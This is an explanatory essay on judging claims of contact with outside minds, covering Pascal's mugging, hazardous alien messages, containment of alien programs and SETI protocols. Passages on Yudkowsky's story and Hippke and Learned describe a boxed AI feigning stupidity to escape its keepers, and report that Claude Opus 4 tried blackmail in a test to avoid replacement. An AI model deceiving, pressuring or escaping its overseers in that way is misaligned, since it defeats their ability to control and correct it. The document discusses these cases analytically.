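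Factoring has held up better as a test. *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms*, a challenge from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, was still labelled "unsolved" in November 2026. The challenge requires a program that can factor at least one number within half an hour, at more than 160,000 times the estimated speed of the best known method. This threshold combines a real improvement of 1,000 times with a factor of 16 for running on several processors at once and a factor of 10 for errors in the estimate. Epoch AI warns that the checking program might reject smaller but still notable advances. The challenge also can't reveal secret methods or progress in quantum computing. Still, a 400-digit factorisation would be harder to explain away in 2026 than a clever proof.

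These tests help least with the question of whether to trust the being. Interactive proofs have the great advantage of working even if the prover is a liar, but for the same reason, passing one is no sign of honesty. A being could answer every question about graphs and chess correctly and then lie about where it came from.

An outside mind could at least prove that its later messages came from the same source as its first. With its first answer, it could publish a very large number whose factors only it knew, then use those factors to sign each message in a way that anyone could check, as computers on Earth already do. Impostors couldn't speak in its name unless they could factor the number. The signatures would not make the messages true, however. If the being signed a promise to cure every disease next year, we would know who made the promise, but no exchange of questions could show that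 the being would keep it, because that depends on what it chooses to do later.

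## Promises and threats from a sender nobody has verified

Most claims of contact come with no proof, but some contain promises or threats so large that ignoring them can seem reckless. Philosophers study this problem through a story called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an enormous reward or threatens enormous harm. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. The stranger's stakes are finite, which makes this argument harder to dismiss than Pascal's.

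### The stranger's arithmetic

Yudkowsky posed the problem in 2007, in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a vast number of people unless you hand over five dollars. This is a claim of contact, because the threat can be real only if we live in a simulation and the stranger is in touch with whoever runs it.

Yudkowsky chose a number that takes a few symbols to write but has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Under a rule like the universal prior, adding a few more symbols makes the claim somewhat less probable but the stake incomparably larger.

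Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him many times over. Pascal answers that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objected to Pascal's earlier reasoning that larger promises are less credible.

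Suppose a stranger says that a simulator will save a trillion people in another world if you pay $5, and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that this is true. Paying would then save 1,000 lives in expectation. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a charity that can prevent one death from malaria for $2,000. At that rate, $5 saves 1/400 of a life, so the stranger seems to offer 400,000 times better value.

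| How you treat the offer | Expected lives saved by $5 |
|---|---|
| Take the numbers at face value | 1,000 |
| Cap the value of any outcome at a million lives | 0.001 |
| Ignore any chance below one in a million | 0 |
| Apply a leverage penalty | 0.000000001 |
| Let rival claimants cancel all but a thousandth of the value | 1 |
| Give the money to the charity instead | 0.0025 |

### Reasons to refuse, and the objections to them

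Capping the value of outcomes, which philosophers call bounded utility, works because saving a trillion lives then counts as no better than saving a million. But it also gives someone who could save two million people no reason to prefer that to saving one million. If value approaches the cap gradually, the change is less abrupt, but extra lives still eventually count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find this especially implausible for suffering, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. The result also depends on where the cap is. With a cap of a hundred million lives instead of a million, paying the stranger would be 40 times better than giving to the charity.

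Another answer is to ignore tiny probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that some chances are too small to care about, while admitting that the threshold is a bit arbitrary. The philosopher Bradley Monton, whose view Wilkinson discusses, adds that we live only once, which is too short a time to expect such gambles to succeed. But suppose a factory exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-ten-million risk of death. Each risk is below a threshold of one in a million, yet about 800 people will die. A defender could add the risks together before applying the threshold, but then the combined probability of ten thousand strangers' independent one-in-a-billion claims would also exceed it.

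Bostrom's Pascal could instead have kept lowering his credence as the promise grew. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who does this. Pascal offers a formula under which the chance of receiving x days of bliss is always less than one in x million, so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then brings in his boss, who says that for any promise of x days, another 2ˣ muggers are silently promising the same, which makes the expected reward unlimited again. Pascal can choose a formula that lowers the chance faster, but the mugger complains that Pascal is choosing formulas to get the answer he wants.

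Robin Hanson's leverage penalty lowers the credence for a better reason. Hanson reasoned that very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a huge number of others. If a trillion lives depend on one person's choice, roughly one person in a trillion is in that position. The penalty therefore divides your credence in the stranger's claim by a trillion, from one in a billion to one in 10²¹. Multiplying that by a trillion lives gives an expected saving of a billionth of a life. The number of lives cancels out, so the stranger gains nothing by promising to save a quadrillion people instead.

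In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky found that the penalty could prevent any evidence from changing a person's mind. He imagines a mugger who promises to save a googolplex of people, a number with a googol (10¹⁰⁰) zeros, and who tears open the sky to prove his powers. Someone who applies the penalty still can't believe the promise, because no evidence a human brain could take in would be strong enough. Such a person would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

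The problem is milder when only a trillion lives are at stake. Paying the stranger would match the expected value of giving to the charity if you saw evidence 2.5 million times more probable if the stranger is telling the truth than if the stranger is lying. Oddly, you would then pay while still almost certain that the stranger was lying. Yudkowsky would prefer to treat a hole in the sky as a sign that his starting credence had been wrong. He adds that the stranger has to produce the hole, since being asked to imagine it is no reason to change one's mind.

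Bostrom's version poses another problem for the penalty because the mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself, so only one person is affected. A defender could count days instead of people, since very few days in a life of a quadrillion days can decide what happens on all the others. That works, but the answer then depends on what we choose to count.

Hiller and Hasan prefer to argue that some other being, who has said nothing, might reward you just as generously for keeping your money. The stranger has drawn your attention to one possibility among many, and the others may offset it. This is a good answer to an offer that somebody has only imagined, like the demands of distant minds in acausal trade.

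The argument that opposite possibilities cancel out is weaker once a stranger has actually spoken. To make paying him worse than giving to the charity, they would have to cancel all but one part in 400,000 of his offer. Yudkowsky doubts that they would cancel so exactly when the stranger has said he would save people, not kill them. One reader of his first post agreed, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that if the stranger isn't an ordinary person, what we know about people may not apply to him, and if he is, he began the conversation with an outrageous lie to get money. So his word is very poor evidence, but if it leaves even one part in a thousand of the offer uncancelled, the expected value of paying is still one life.

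### Why some philosophers would take the gamble

Some philosophers think we should follow expected value even here. Wilkinson defends a view he calls fanaticism, which holds that any certain benefit, however large, is worth giving up for any chance, however small, of a large enough finite prize. The *introduction to expected value fanaticism* illustrates this with a potion that will almost certainly kill you but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you, your family and your friends a trillion happy years each. Most people would refuse it, although it offers each person an expected thousand years.

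Beckstead and Thomas describe a paradox that shows why refusing such gambles is harder to justify than it seems. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you will almost certainly die that night.

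If you think the last ticket is better than the first, Beckstead and Thomas call you reckless. If you refuse to swap some ticket for the next, they call you timid, because you turn down a gain, however large, to avoid a slight fall in probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of good, and don't explore the third option in depth.

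One of Wilkinson's arguments against timidity relies on our uncertainty about ancient history. Suppose you would choose a modest certain benefit over a long shot, whatever had happened in the ancient Indus Valley. You don't know how good or bad life there was, so you don't know the total value of the world's history either. Wilkinson shows that, with some kinds of uncertainty about the past and a large enough prize, the long shot gives at least as high a chance as the certain benefit of reaching any given total, and a higher chance of reaching some totals. It is hard to deny that this makes the long shot better. You would then have to take it now, even though you would reject it if you knew what had happened in the Indus Valley, whatever that was. Wilkinson defends the related argument about ancient Egypt against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

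The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws the opposite lesson in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He thinks decision theory fails when values are huge, and that we can set it aside when it gives bad results. Most people live this way, but this approach leaves open when to stop trusting the theory.

A civilisation does not have to settle this dispute before it answers the stranger. A claim of contact comes with no stated probability, unlike the devil's offer and Wilkinson's cases, so someone who accepts fanaticism can still apply a leverage penalty and keep the $5. They would also have to compare the stranger's offer with every other long shot, including scientific research that might enable an enormous number of good lives in the far future, and the stranger has given them no reason to rank his offer first.

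### What paying would encourage

The argument so far assumes that we meet the stranger only once. If a civilisation rewards strangers who make such claims, more people will make them. As one reader of Yudkowsky's first post put it, anyone could then exploit us with a few unfounded assertions and big enough numbers.

The price would also rise. At $2,000 a life, an expected thousand lives would justify paying the stranger $2 million, not $5. If our credence stayed the same, a stranger who said a quadrillion instead of a trillion could ask for $2 billion. The larger claim takes no more effort to make, and even a being with real powers would have a motive to exaggerate them, so the number in a message is weak evidence of what is at stake.

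More false claims also make each claim less credible. Suppose one claimant in a billion is genuine, and that paying claimants attracts a million impostors for every one there was before. The number of genuine claimants stays the same, so the chance that a given claimant is genuine falls to one in 10¹⁵. Paying $5 then saves an expected 0.001 lives, fewer than giving the $5 to the charity would.

This doesn't fully answer someone who puts no limit on the value of outcomes, because a large enough promise can outweigh any number of impostors. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for his own mistakes in calculating expected value. The two friends consider how far this would help Pascal plan to avoid future muggings. Planning ahead is attractive because a person being mugged is calculating with numbers that the mugger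 chose.

Threats are easier to deal with than promises. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recommends committing in advance to ignore blackmail and to accept only trades that benefit both sides. Ignoring blackmail is also the usual answer to acausal threats, and it works here for the same reason. But the policy gives Pascal no reason to refuse Bostrom's mugger, who offers exactly the kind of trade it allows.

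### Asking for proof first

The natural reply to a promise is to ask for proof. A sender who can save a trillion people can presumably factor a 400-digit number. They could also deliver a small part of what they promised in advance, such as by curing a patient whom doctors have chosen. Unlike a test of ability, this would also be some evidence that the sender keeps promises. Hiller and Hasan make a similar point when their Pascal recalls losing money in St Petersburg at a game with an unlimited expected prize, where the house had at least shown him stacks of cash.

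Asking for proof takes little more than time, but it is harder to know what to do if the sender refuses. Suppose genuine senders would provide proof 99 times in 100 and impostors never could. A refusal then divides the odds that the sender is genuine by 100, and the expected number of lives at stake falls from a thousand to ten. Someone who takes the numbers at face value would therefore still pay after a refusal. If senders knew this, impostors would lose nothing by refusing, and genuine senders would have little reason to provide proof.

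Asking senders to pass a test therefore works only if we are prepared to refuse what they ask for when they don't pass. If we always refused, we would lose the offer of one genuine sender in a hundred, but an impostor who couldn't pass the test would gain nothing by making a claim. Genuine senders who want something from us would also have a reason to take the test.

A sender might have a good excuse for not demonstrating its abilities. It may be able to transmit only a few hundred bits, or it may know about a danger but be unable to do anything about it. If it claims great power, the excuse undermines its promise, since whatever prevents it from curing one patient would probably prevent it from saving a trillion. If it claims only to know something, it can tell us where to look. A message that gave the position of an unknown comet on course for Earth would be worth checking, and once astronomers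 found the comet, it would no longer matter who sent the message.

A deadline too short for checking is a reason to doubt the sender. Impostors have good reason to hurry us, because checking exposes them. If half of impostors set such a deadline and only one genuine sender in twenty does, the deadline cuts the odds that the sender is genuine to a tenth of what they were. A one-hour deadline would be especially odd in a radio message from 100 light years away, since the sender would have had to predict a century ago that we would have an hour to act. Real emergencies also have deadlines, but those come from a danger we can look for.

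If an unverified sender tells us to vaccinate children, we should do it because vaccines work, but we should not trust the sender any more as a result. An impostor could begin with good advice to make us obey bad advice later. We would have no reason of our own to grant a request that merely seems harmless, such as broadcasting a string of meaningless numbers, and we might be wrong about the harm.

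### Judging an instruction without its sender

In all these cases, we should treat an instruction from an unverified sender as though it had no sender, and follow it only if reasons we can check justify it. We should ignore the sender's claims about itself because an impostor could make the same claims.

We can check a source's track record. If a source had correctly predicted fifty earthquakes, and no one could explain how, we should evacuate the next city it named. Its record would give us reason to trust its earthquake predictions, but not its advice on how to govern ourselves.

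The rule does not let us dismiss every argument about tiny chances. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint without claiming magical powers. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions could affect humanity's fate. Anyone can examine his reasons, so the rule requires us to consider them. If his argument fails, it must be for one of the reasons already discussed, such as a limit on value or a better use for the money.

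Following the rule could also be disastrous. Suppose an anonymous message says that using a certain radio frequency after Friday will wake an ancient weapon that will destroy the Earth. The sender offers no proof, and astronomers find nothing to support the claim. If the message is true and people follow the rule by continuing to use the frequency, eight billion people will die.

Whether we should take that risk depends on the cost of complying. If giving up the frequency cost $10 billion, the same money could save five million lives at the charity's rate. Complying would then be worthwhile only if more than one such message in 1,600 were true. That proportion would be very hard to defend, since nobody has yet verified any message from an outside intelligence.

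If complying cost only $1 million, the break-even chance would be one in 16 million, and someone deciding this single case might reasonably comply. Under the rule we would still refuse, because a company that wanted to shut down a rival's broadcasts could send the next message, and we would have no better grounds for ignoring that one than we had for ignoring the first. This argument is much weaker if a government can comply secretly, because impostors wouldn't learn that the message had worked.

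## Messages whose contents could do harm

Suppose astronomers confirm that a signal came from another civilisation and find a long message in it, but don't know what the sender wants. The contents could do harm through their effect on people, for instance by starting a panic, or on computers. Researchers disagree about how serious these dangers are and whether anyone could contain such a message.

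### A fast mind at the end of a slow channel

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a story about how much a clever mind could learn from very few signals. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could become an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each change gives one bit. The changes stop after seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

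The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern nearly repeats every 512 groups, so people lay the groups out in a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, two theories remain: the grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or the starting position of a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. To test the theories, people show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' own models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and rules out the automaton. From later grids, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

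After thousands of years, the grids show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word "rock". Humans conclude that they live in a simulation and that its makers are not very bright. A million years later, the makers explain how to reply, and humans pretend to be stupid too. They talk the makers into giving them access to a computer network and use it to have human-controlled machines built. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the makers, who never suspect anything.

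The humans in the story, with whom most readers side, are in the position of an AI that its programmers have shut in a box. The slow makers stand for us, and we would be in their position if we ran a program from another civilisation, because it could learn from everything we typed. The comparison doesn't extend to a fixed text, whose author had to finish it without ever observing us.

The story depends on several assumptions, the first of which is an enormous difference in speed. The humans have half a billion years to think in three of their makers' days, or nearly 2,000 years for each of the makers' seconds. A grid every ten years is slow for the humans, but ten years is about five thousandths of a second for the makers, so they are sending about 800 million bits a second. That is more than the raw output of a basic webcam, while a person typing enters about 30 bits a second. The story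 therefore gives more reason to avoid showing video to a boxed mind than to avoid typing to it.

The data must also be relevant to what the mind wants to know. On average, one bit rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 40 well-chosen bits could single out one possibility in a trillion. But a reader objected that a video of a falling rock could come from almost any species and would reveal little about the psychology of whoever filmed it. Another pointed out that the story's Einsteins had grown up with a whole world to learn from. An alien program could already contain its makers' knowledge, which answers the second objection better than the first.

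Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. When a reader asked for a demonstration, he answered that any AI able to give one would be deadly unless somebody had already worked out how to make it friendly. That may be a good reason not to run the experiment, but it leaves the claim untested. Yudkowsky's story also depends on the makers continuing to talk and agreeing to connect the humans to their network. If they had refused, the humans would have understood them well but been unable to act on that understanding.

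### Carrigan's infected signal

The worry about real signals began with computer viruses. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Richard Carrigan of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory suggested that signals from space might contain harmful information and that people should learn how to decontaminate them. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) describes a second paper in which Carrigan argued that sending a great deal of information at the speed of light takes few resources, even with present technology. A message could easily be so large that nobody would understand its purpose.

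Critics replied that alien code would not run on our machines. A virus has to fit the system it attacks, and Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, points out that viruses written for Windows usually don't affect Macs. A sender hundreds of light years away would have to guess the design of computers that did not exist when the signal was sent. Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, found parts of Carrigan's hypothesis unsupportable, though he accepted that a civilisation within a few dozen light years could send us digital messages. SC Media reported that Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, saw little to worry about because radio searches averaged the signal over time, which wipes out any detailed content.

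Shostak's point would protect us only for a while, because anyone who found a signal would soon build equipment to record its details. The compatibility point is much stronger and makes accidental infection very unlikely, but it doesn't protect us if we run the message on purpose. The sender could describe a simple imaginary computer with a few basic operations and include a program written for it. Our engineers could simulate that computer on their own machines, and the program would work as the sender intended.

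### Hippke and Learned's choice

Michael Hippke and John Learned's *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018) starts with messages that people could study on paper. A printed page can't infect a computer, but its contents could still do harm. A sentence announcing that the Sun will explode tomorrow might cause panic whether or not it was true, and a longer text might demoralise a whole culture.

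Their example of a printable message comes from a public decoding contest described in Heller (2017), *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*. The astronomer René Heller published an invented message of 1,902,341 bits. That number is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests laying the bits out as seven pictures of 359 by 757 dots. Anyone could print the pictures and work on them with the computers switched off.

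A larger message might contain long calculations or huge diagrams, and the sender might have compressed it to save transmission time. Nobody could carry out billions of decompression steps by hand, so Hippke and Learned conclude that we would need a computer, which would then be running alien code. Even TeX, which scientists use to typeset equations, is a full programming language, so a document written in a similar system could contain a hidden program.

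Some computing is safer than this part of their argument makes it sound. If the decompression rule is "write the next symbol 40 times", we could write our own program to follow it, and the program would only produce a longer list of symbols. The danger comes from instructions we can't understand, or from a program whose output can persuade people or control equipment.

Their most extreme case is a message that claims to be a galactic library in the form of an AI that will answer questions. They imagine running it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. But the library is useful only if people talk to it, and safety then depends on all of them refusing every dangerous request, whatever the AI offers in return. If news got out, the public might also demand its release. Cooper adds that in Anthropic's tests, the AI model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional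 engineer to avoid being replaced. So an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to try to pressure its keepers, but the test didn't measure how often real people would give in, because the engineer was invented.

Hippke and Learned then say that the AI will eventually get out because the chance of escape in any period is above zero, but that doesn't follow. If the chance were 1% a year, the total would reach 63% over a century, but only about 5% if the keepers shut the experiment down after five years. If they halved the yearly chance each year from that level, the total would never exceed 2%. People may well be unable to get better at guarding a far cleverer mind, but that needs a separate argument.

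"Message decontamination is impossible" (Hippke and Learned, 2018) argues that the only way to avoid all risk from a complex message is to destroy it. The paper still strongly encourages people to read such a message, on the grounds that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. Whether that advice is good depends on which losses we count. Suppose the message contained an AI that offered a cure for cancer, and running it had one chance in 1,000 of killing all eight billion of us. The expected loss would be eight million lives. Cancer kills roughly that many people every year, so the cure would soon make up for it. But if we also count everyone who would never be born after an extinction, even a cure for every disease might not be enough. The one in 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody has a way to estimate the real chance.

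Hippke and Learned apply the same caution to messages we send. They recommend plain text, pictures and music in simple formats, with no code.

### Whether anyone could prove a program safe

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, argue that a weaker mind can't in general prove that a stronger one is harmless by examining its program without running it. They were thinking of a probe that humanity might send to meet other civilisations, but they note that a radio signal might also turn out to be a program.

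Hein and Baxter rely on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a proof system can prove about itself. For any statement X, if the system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can also prove X. So if the system can't prove X, it also can't prove that a proof of X would be trustworthy. Hein and Baxter let X be "the alien program is safe". They say that the checker's powers of deduction are weaker than the program's, and conclude that the checker can't establish that the program is safe.

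The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, and that limit doesn't depend on how clever a program's author was. A superintelligence could send us ten lines of code that print the first thousand prime numbers and stop, and a good student could prove that they do nothing else.

An older argument, in the style of Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, better supports the claim that we can't do this in general. Suppose a checker can tell whether any given program will ever print a forbidden word. We then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will print the word, it stops without printing it. Otherwise, it prints the word. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program. People could still run only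 the programs that their checker had cleared, but an alien AI would almost certainly not be among them.

The sender of a program could attach a proof that it is safe, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. This would work for a narrow promise, for example that the program will stop within a million steps and produce only a picture. But nobody knows how to write "this program won't harm humanity" as a mathematical statement, so a proof couldn't guarantee that.

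Hein and Baxter admit that their proof covers only a limited formal case. They also expect an alien AI to have different values from ours, because so many designs are possible, and infer that it would probably not cooperate with us. This inference is hasty, because parties who want different things can still cooperate, as a baker and a customer do when both gain from a sale. Hein and Baxter themselves suggest that the two sides might avoid harming each other if the AI were capable of empathy.

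### When a beacon turns out to contain a message

The astronomer Michael Garrett led the 2026 revision of the Declaration of Principles, the SETI community's voluntary rules for handling a detection. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) worries less about hostile senders than about people misreading a harmless message, acting on a wrong decoding or competing to exploit what they found.

Garrett bases his argument on the difference between a beacon and an information-rich signal. A beacon shows only that a transmitter exists, so astronomers can publish everything about it and nobody can misuse the data. An information-rich signal carries content we could recover, which might include engineering or biology that somebody could apply. Astronomers would have to decide both whether the signal was real and what to do with its content.

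Researchers might not know at first which kind of signal they had found. A steady tone could come with a much weaker signal, spread over a wider band, that only a more sensitive telescope would pick up. They might notice some structure, recover a string of symbols years later and understand them later still. Statistics would not show for certain whether there was a message, because a well-compressed message looks almost exactly like noise, and interference can produce patterns that look like a message. By the time anyone realised what the signal contained, observatories around the world would probably have recordings of it. News of blc1 reached the press while astronomers were still analysing it. Garrett therefore thinks that controlling access is unrealistic.

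Misreading could be a bigger problem now that AI systems can help with decoding. These systems are already good at recognising how a radio signal carries information, but working out what the information means is a different task. Garrett warns that a system trained only on human languages and pictures may find familiar meanings that aren't there. Its translation could be wrong even if it is fluent and consistent.

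The test in Yudkowsky's story offers some protection. If researchers gave a decoding team only part of the message, a correct account of its structure should help the team predict the rest. The chance of guessing 100 hidden bits correctly is about one in 10³⁰. But this tests only the team's account of the message's structure. In the story, both of the leading theories did well on the hidden rows, and a second grid was needed to show which was right. Scientists could directly check any claims the message made about nature, although Garrett points out that this might take years.

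### A Sign in Space

An art project called *A Sign in Space* provided a small rehearsal. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that the artist Daniela de Paulis had composed with a few astronomers and computer scientists. Radio observatories on Earth recorded it, and the organisers invited the public to decode it. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that a community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw signal in ten days. Working out what it showed took about a year. In June 2024 an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, sent de Paulis a picture of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

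The amino acids were not visible in the original image. In an account released by the SETI Institute, the solver describes starting with 625 points that resembled a star map. He divided the image into two-by-two-pixel blocks, and wherever a block contained exactly one point, he moved that point a quarter turn around the block. After 6,625 rounds, the points formed the amino acids for a single frame that lasted about a tenth of a second.

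This supports Hippke and Learned's claim that we may need computers to read a message, but it also shows that we can use a computer to read one without running somebody else's program. The Chaffins wrote their own software to apply a rule that fits in a sentence, so they knew what every step would do.

A real message would be harder to decode. Humans composed this one and drew the molecules in ordinary chemical notation. They also knew the answer, so they could pick it out from the hundreds of solutions people submitted. Even so, the picture's meaning is still open to interpretation. Agreement among decoders might not help much either. In Heller's contest, about half of the successful entrants worked independently, while the rest had help from online discussions and spoilers. If a thousand people announced the same translation of an alien text, we would first have to find out how many had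 reached it independently.

### Could one country keep a message to itself?

A government that thought a message contained valuable technology might try to stop others from getting it. Ken Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, made this argument with his colleague John Traphagan in 2020 and summarises it in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian 2020). Exchanging messages with another star takes a large radio observatory and specialised staff, and he supposes the world has about a dozen such observatories. That is far fewer than the sites American and allied forces decided to attack in Iraq. A superpower might therefore think it could keep its own access and destroy everyone else's, which could lead to a world war over information.

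This could happen even if the message contained nothing useful, as long as some government believed otherwise. Wisian and Traphagan wanted the people who run radio telescopes to learn from the security at places like nuclear power stations and biological weapons laboratories.

The astronomer Jason Wright, the philosopher Chelsea Haramia and the lawyer Gabriel Swiney replied in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* that a dozen is too low. They argue that astronomers need large, flexible telescopes to search for a signal of unknown position and frequency. Once they have found one, they need only a narrowband receiver and a dish that can follow one point in the sky to listen to it. That would cost between tens of thousands and a few million dollars, and thousands of existing satellite dishes could do the job, working together if necessary.

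A monopoly on conversation with aliens would also be of little use. A reply would take years to arrive even from the nearest star, and at least four centuries from most of the stars that SETI researchers search, so rival countries would have plenty of time to build their own equipment. The first country to read about new physics in a message would not necessarily benefit either. Medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons, and if one modern country knew enough to use an alien discovery, its rivals would probably soon be able to use it too.

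Wright, Haramia and Swiney think that heavy security could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. If soldiers surrounded a telescope, other governments might conclude that it had found something. Secrecy would probably fail anyway, since even the secrets of nuclear weapons leaked within a few years. They add that a country might prefer the prestige of announcing the discovery to any advantage from hiding it.

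Their case is convincing for conversations but weaker for a message that arrives complete. As Garrett points out, someone could profit from such a message just by being the first to decode and use it, even if others received it too. Wide reception would prevent a monopoly on the signal, but it would also add competitors to the race to use it. The argument from cheap receivers also fails for a physical object, because whoever held an alien probe with a library in its memory could keep everyone else away from it.

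Garrett's main addition to this debate is that companies could join the race. Some already have the computing power, AI systems and ground-station networks to record and study a signal on their own, and they have no duty to tell anyone what they find. A company that learned from a message how to make a better battery could sell the battery without saying where the idea came from. The organisers of *A Sign in Space* had to guard against commercial interest in a message that everyone knew was invented. But private money does not always lead to secrecy. Breakthrough Listen, the privately funded search that found blc1, makes its data public.

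A reader of Wisian's article warned that somebody could fake a contact to disrupt an opponent. A government that announced a secret alien textbook on weapons might frighten its rivals even if the book did not exist. The rivals would have good reason to doubt the announcement if it gave no position in the sky where they could point their own telescopes.

### Precautions that both sides could accept

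Destroying a message works only if nobody else has a copy. But astronomers can't be confident that a signal is real until another observatory has picked it up, and by then at least two groups have a copy. If the signal repeats, anyone can record it again.

Suppose 200 groups each have a copy of an alien program, and each has an independent 2% chance of running it against all advice. The chance that at least one will run it is 98%. If an agreement cut each group's chance to 0.01%, the overall chance would fall to about 2%. One group destroying its copy would barely reduce the overall chance, so it is much more useful to persuade the other groups to be careful.

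Researchers could still read the message. They could start with pictures and plain text, using software that humans had written and understood, and store any programs as data without running them. If the sender was friendly, we would lose only time. Not running the programs would address most of Hippke and Learned's concern, because a stored program can't bargain with anyone. Researchers could also still share the signal, as Garrett thinks they should. Garrett told Cooper that a download studied in quarantine would probably still pose some risk of making an outside connection, which is another reason not to run it.

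The two sides are closer on secrecy than their dispute suggests. Wisian wants binding treaties and international observatories that would share their data continuously with every partner country. Wright, Haramia and Swiney want observatories to publish raw data as soon as they can, and countries to place trusted researchers in one another's projects. They also want scientists to teach officials, before a signal arrives, how hard it would be to monopolise one. Both sides would protect researchers, who could face harassment or worse. The proposal to guard telescopes like nuclear power stations fails because thousands of ordinary dishes could receive the same signal.

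Garrett thinks openness should be the default, but he acknowledges its drawbacks. Once people have copied a message's contents widely, nobody can take them back, and researchers may have to decide what to release before they understand it. A defender of some secrecy could reply that researchers can release a signal without its translation. If one team worked out that a passage described how to make a deadly virus, it could share the recording and delay publishing that translation. Others would probably translate the passage eventually, but public health agencies might gain some months to prepare. Garrett suggests learning from the rules for biological research that could do both good and harm, where scientists already face this kind of decision.

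We should act only on what we can check in any message we manage to read, as the rule for unverified senders requires. Doctors could test a medicine in the usual way, but we should not build a machine that nobody understands. The rule would also protect us from our own mistakes, because a medicine based on a bad translation would fail its trials, as would one from a dishonest sender.

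## Rules for checking, announcing and answering a contact

Astronomers have had written rules since 1989 for what to do if they find a message from another civilisation. The International Academy of Astronautics issued the current version, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), which SETI researchers usually call the post-detection protocols. The rules give some detail on how to check and announce a discovery but much less on how to answer a message, and they don't apply to claims of contact from outside astronomy.

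### Three versions of the rules

By the 1980s, interference from radar and other human sources had given SETI researchers several false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud* describes the fear that someone would exploit a false alarm for publicity, or that enthusiasts would embarrass the field by announcing a discovery too soon. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) therefore asked discoverers to check their evidence, then tell the other groups that had joined the agreement, and to make no public announcement until they knew whether the evidence was credible.

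The internet soon made this orderly sequence look dated, and SETI League (2010), the first organisation to adopt the second version, gave that as the reason for the change. MIT Technology Review's *Too bad we didn't find aliens before the internet was invented* (2016) reports that Duncan Forgan and Alexander Scholz of the University of St Andrews were calling for another revision because social media could distort the news as well as spread it.

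The Academy's SETI committee started work on the third version in 2022 and approved it in a vote that ended in January 2026. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that more than 350 researchers had been involved. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, the drafters invited roughly that many people to comment in August 2025, and 30 replied. Most of the 30 liked the draft, but we don't know what those who didn't reply thought.

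| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to it | Parties to the declaration | Signatories | Nobody signs |
| While checking | Tell other parties and national authorities, but not the public | No duty to disclose, and no premature disclosure | No duty to disclose, but researchers may speak to stop rumours |
| After confirmation | Tell the public, the UN Secretary-General and a list of scientific bodies | Tell the public, the Secretary-General and the International Astronomical Union | Tell the public, the Secretary-General and a longer list that includes UN space bodies |
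| Explaining a candidate to the public | No set method | Rio scale or an equivalent | Best practice in science communication |
| Researchers' safety | Not covered | Not covered | Institutions should protect them |
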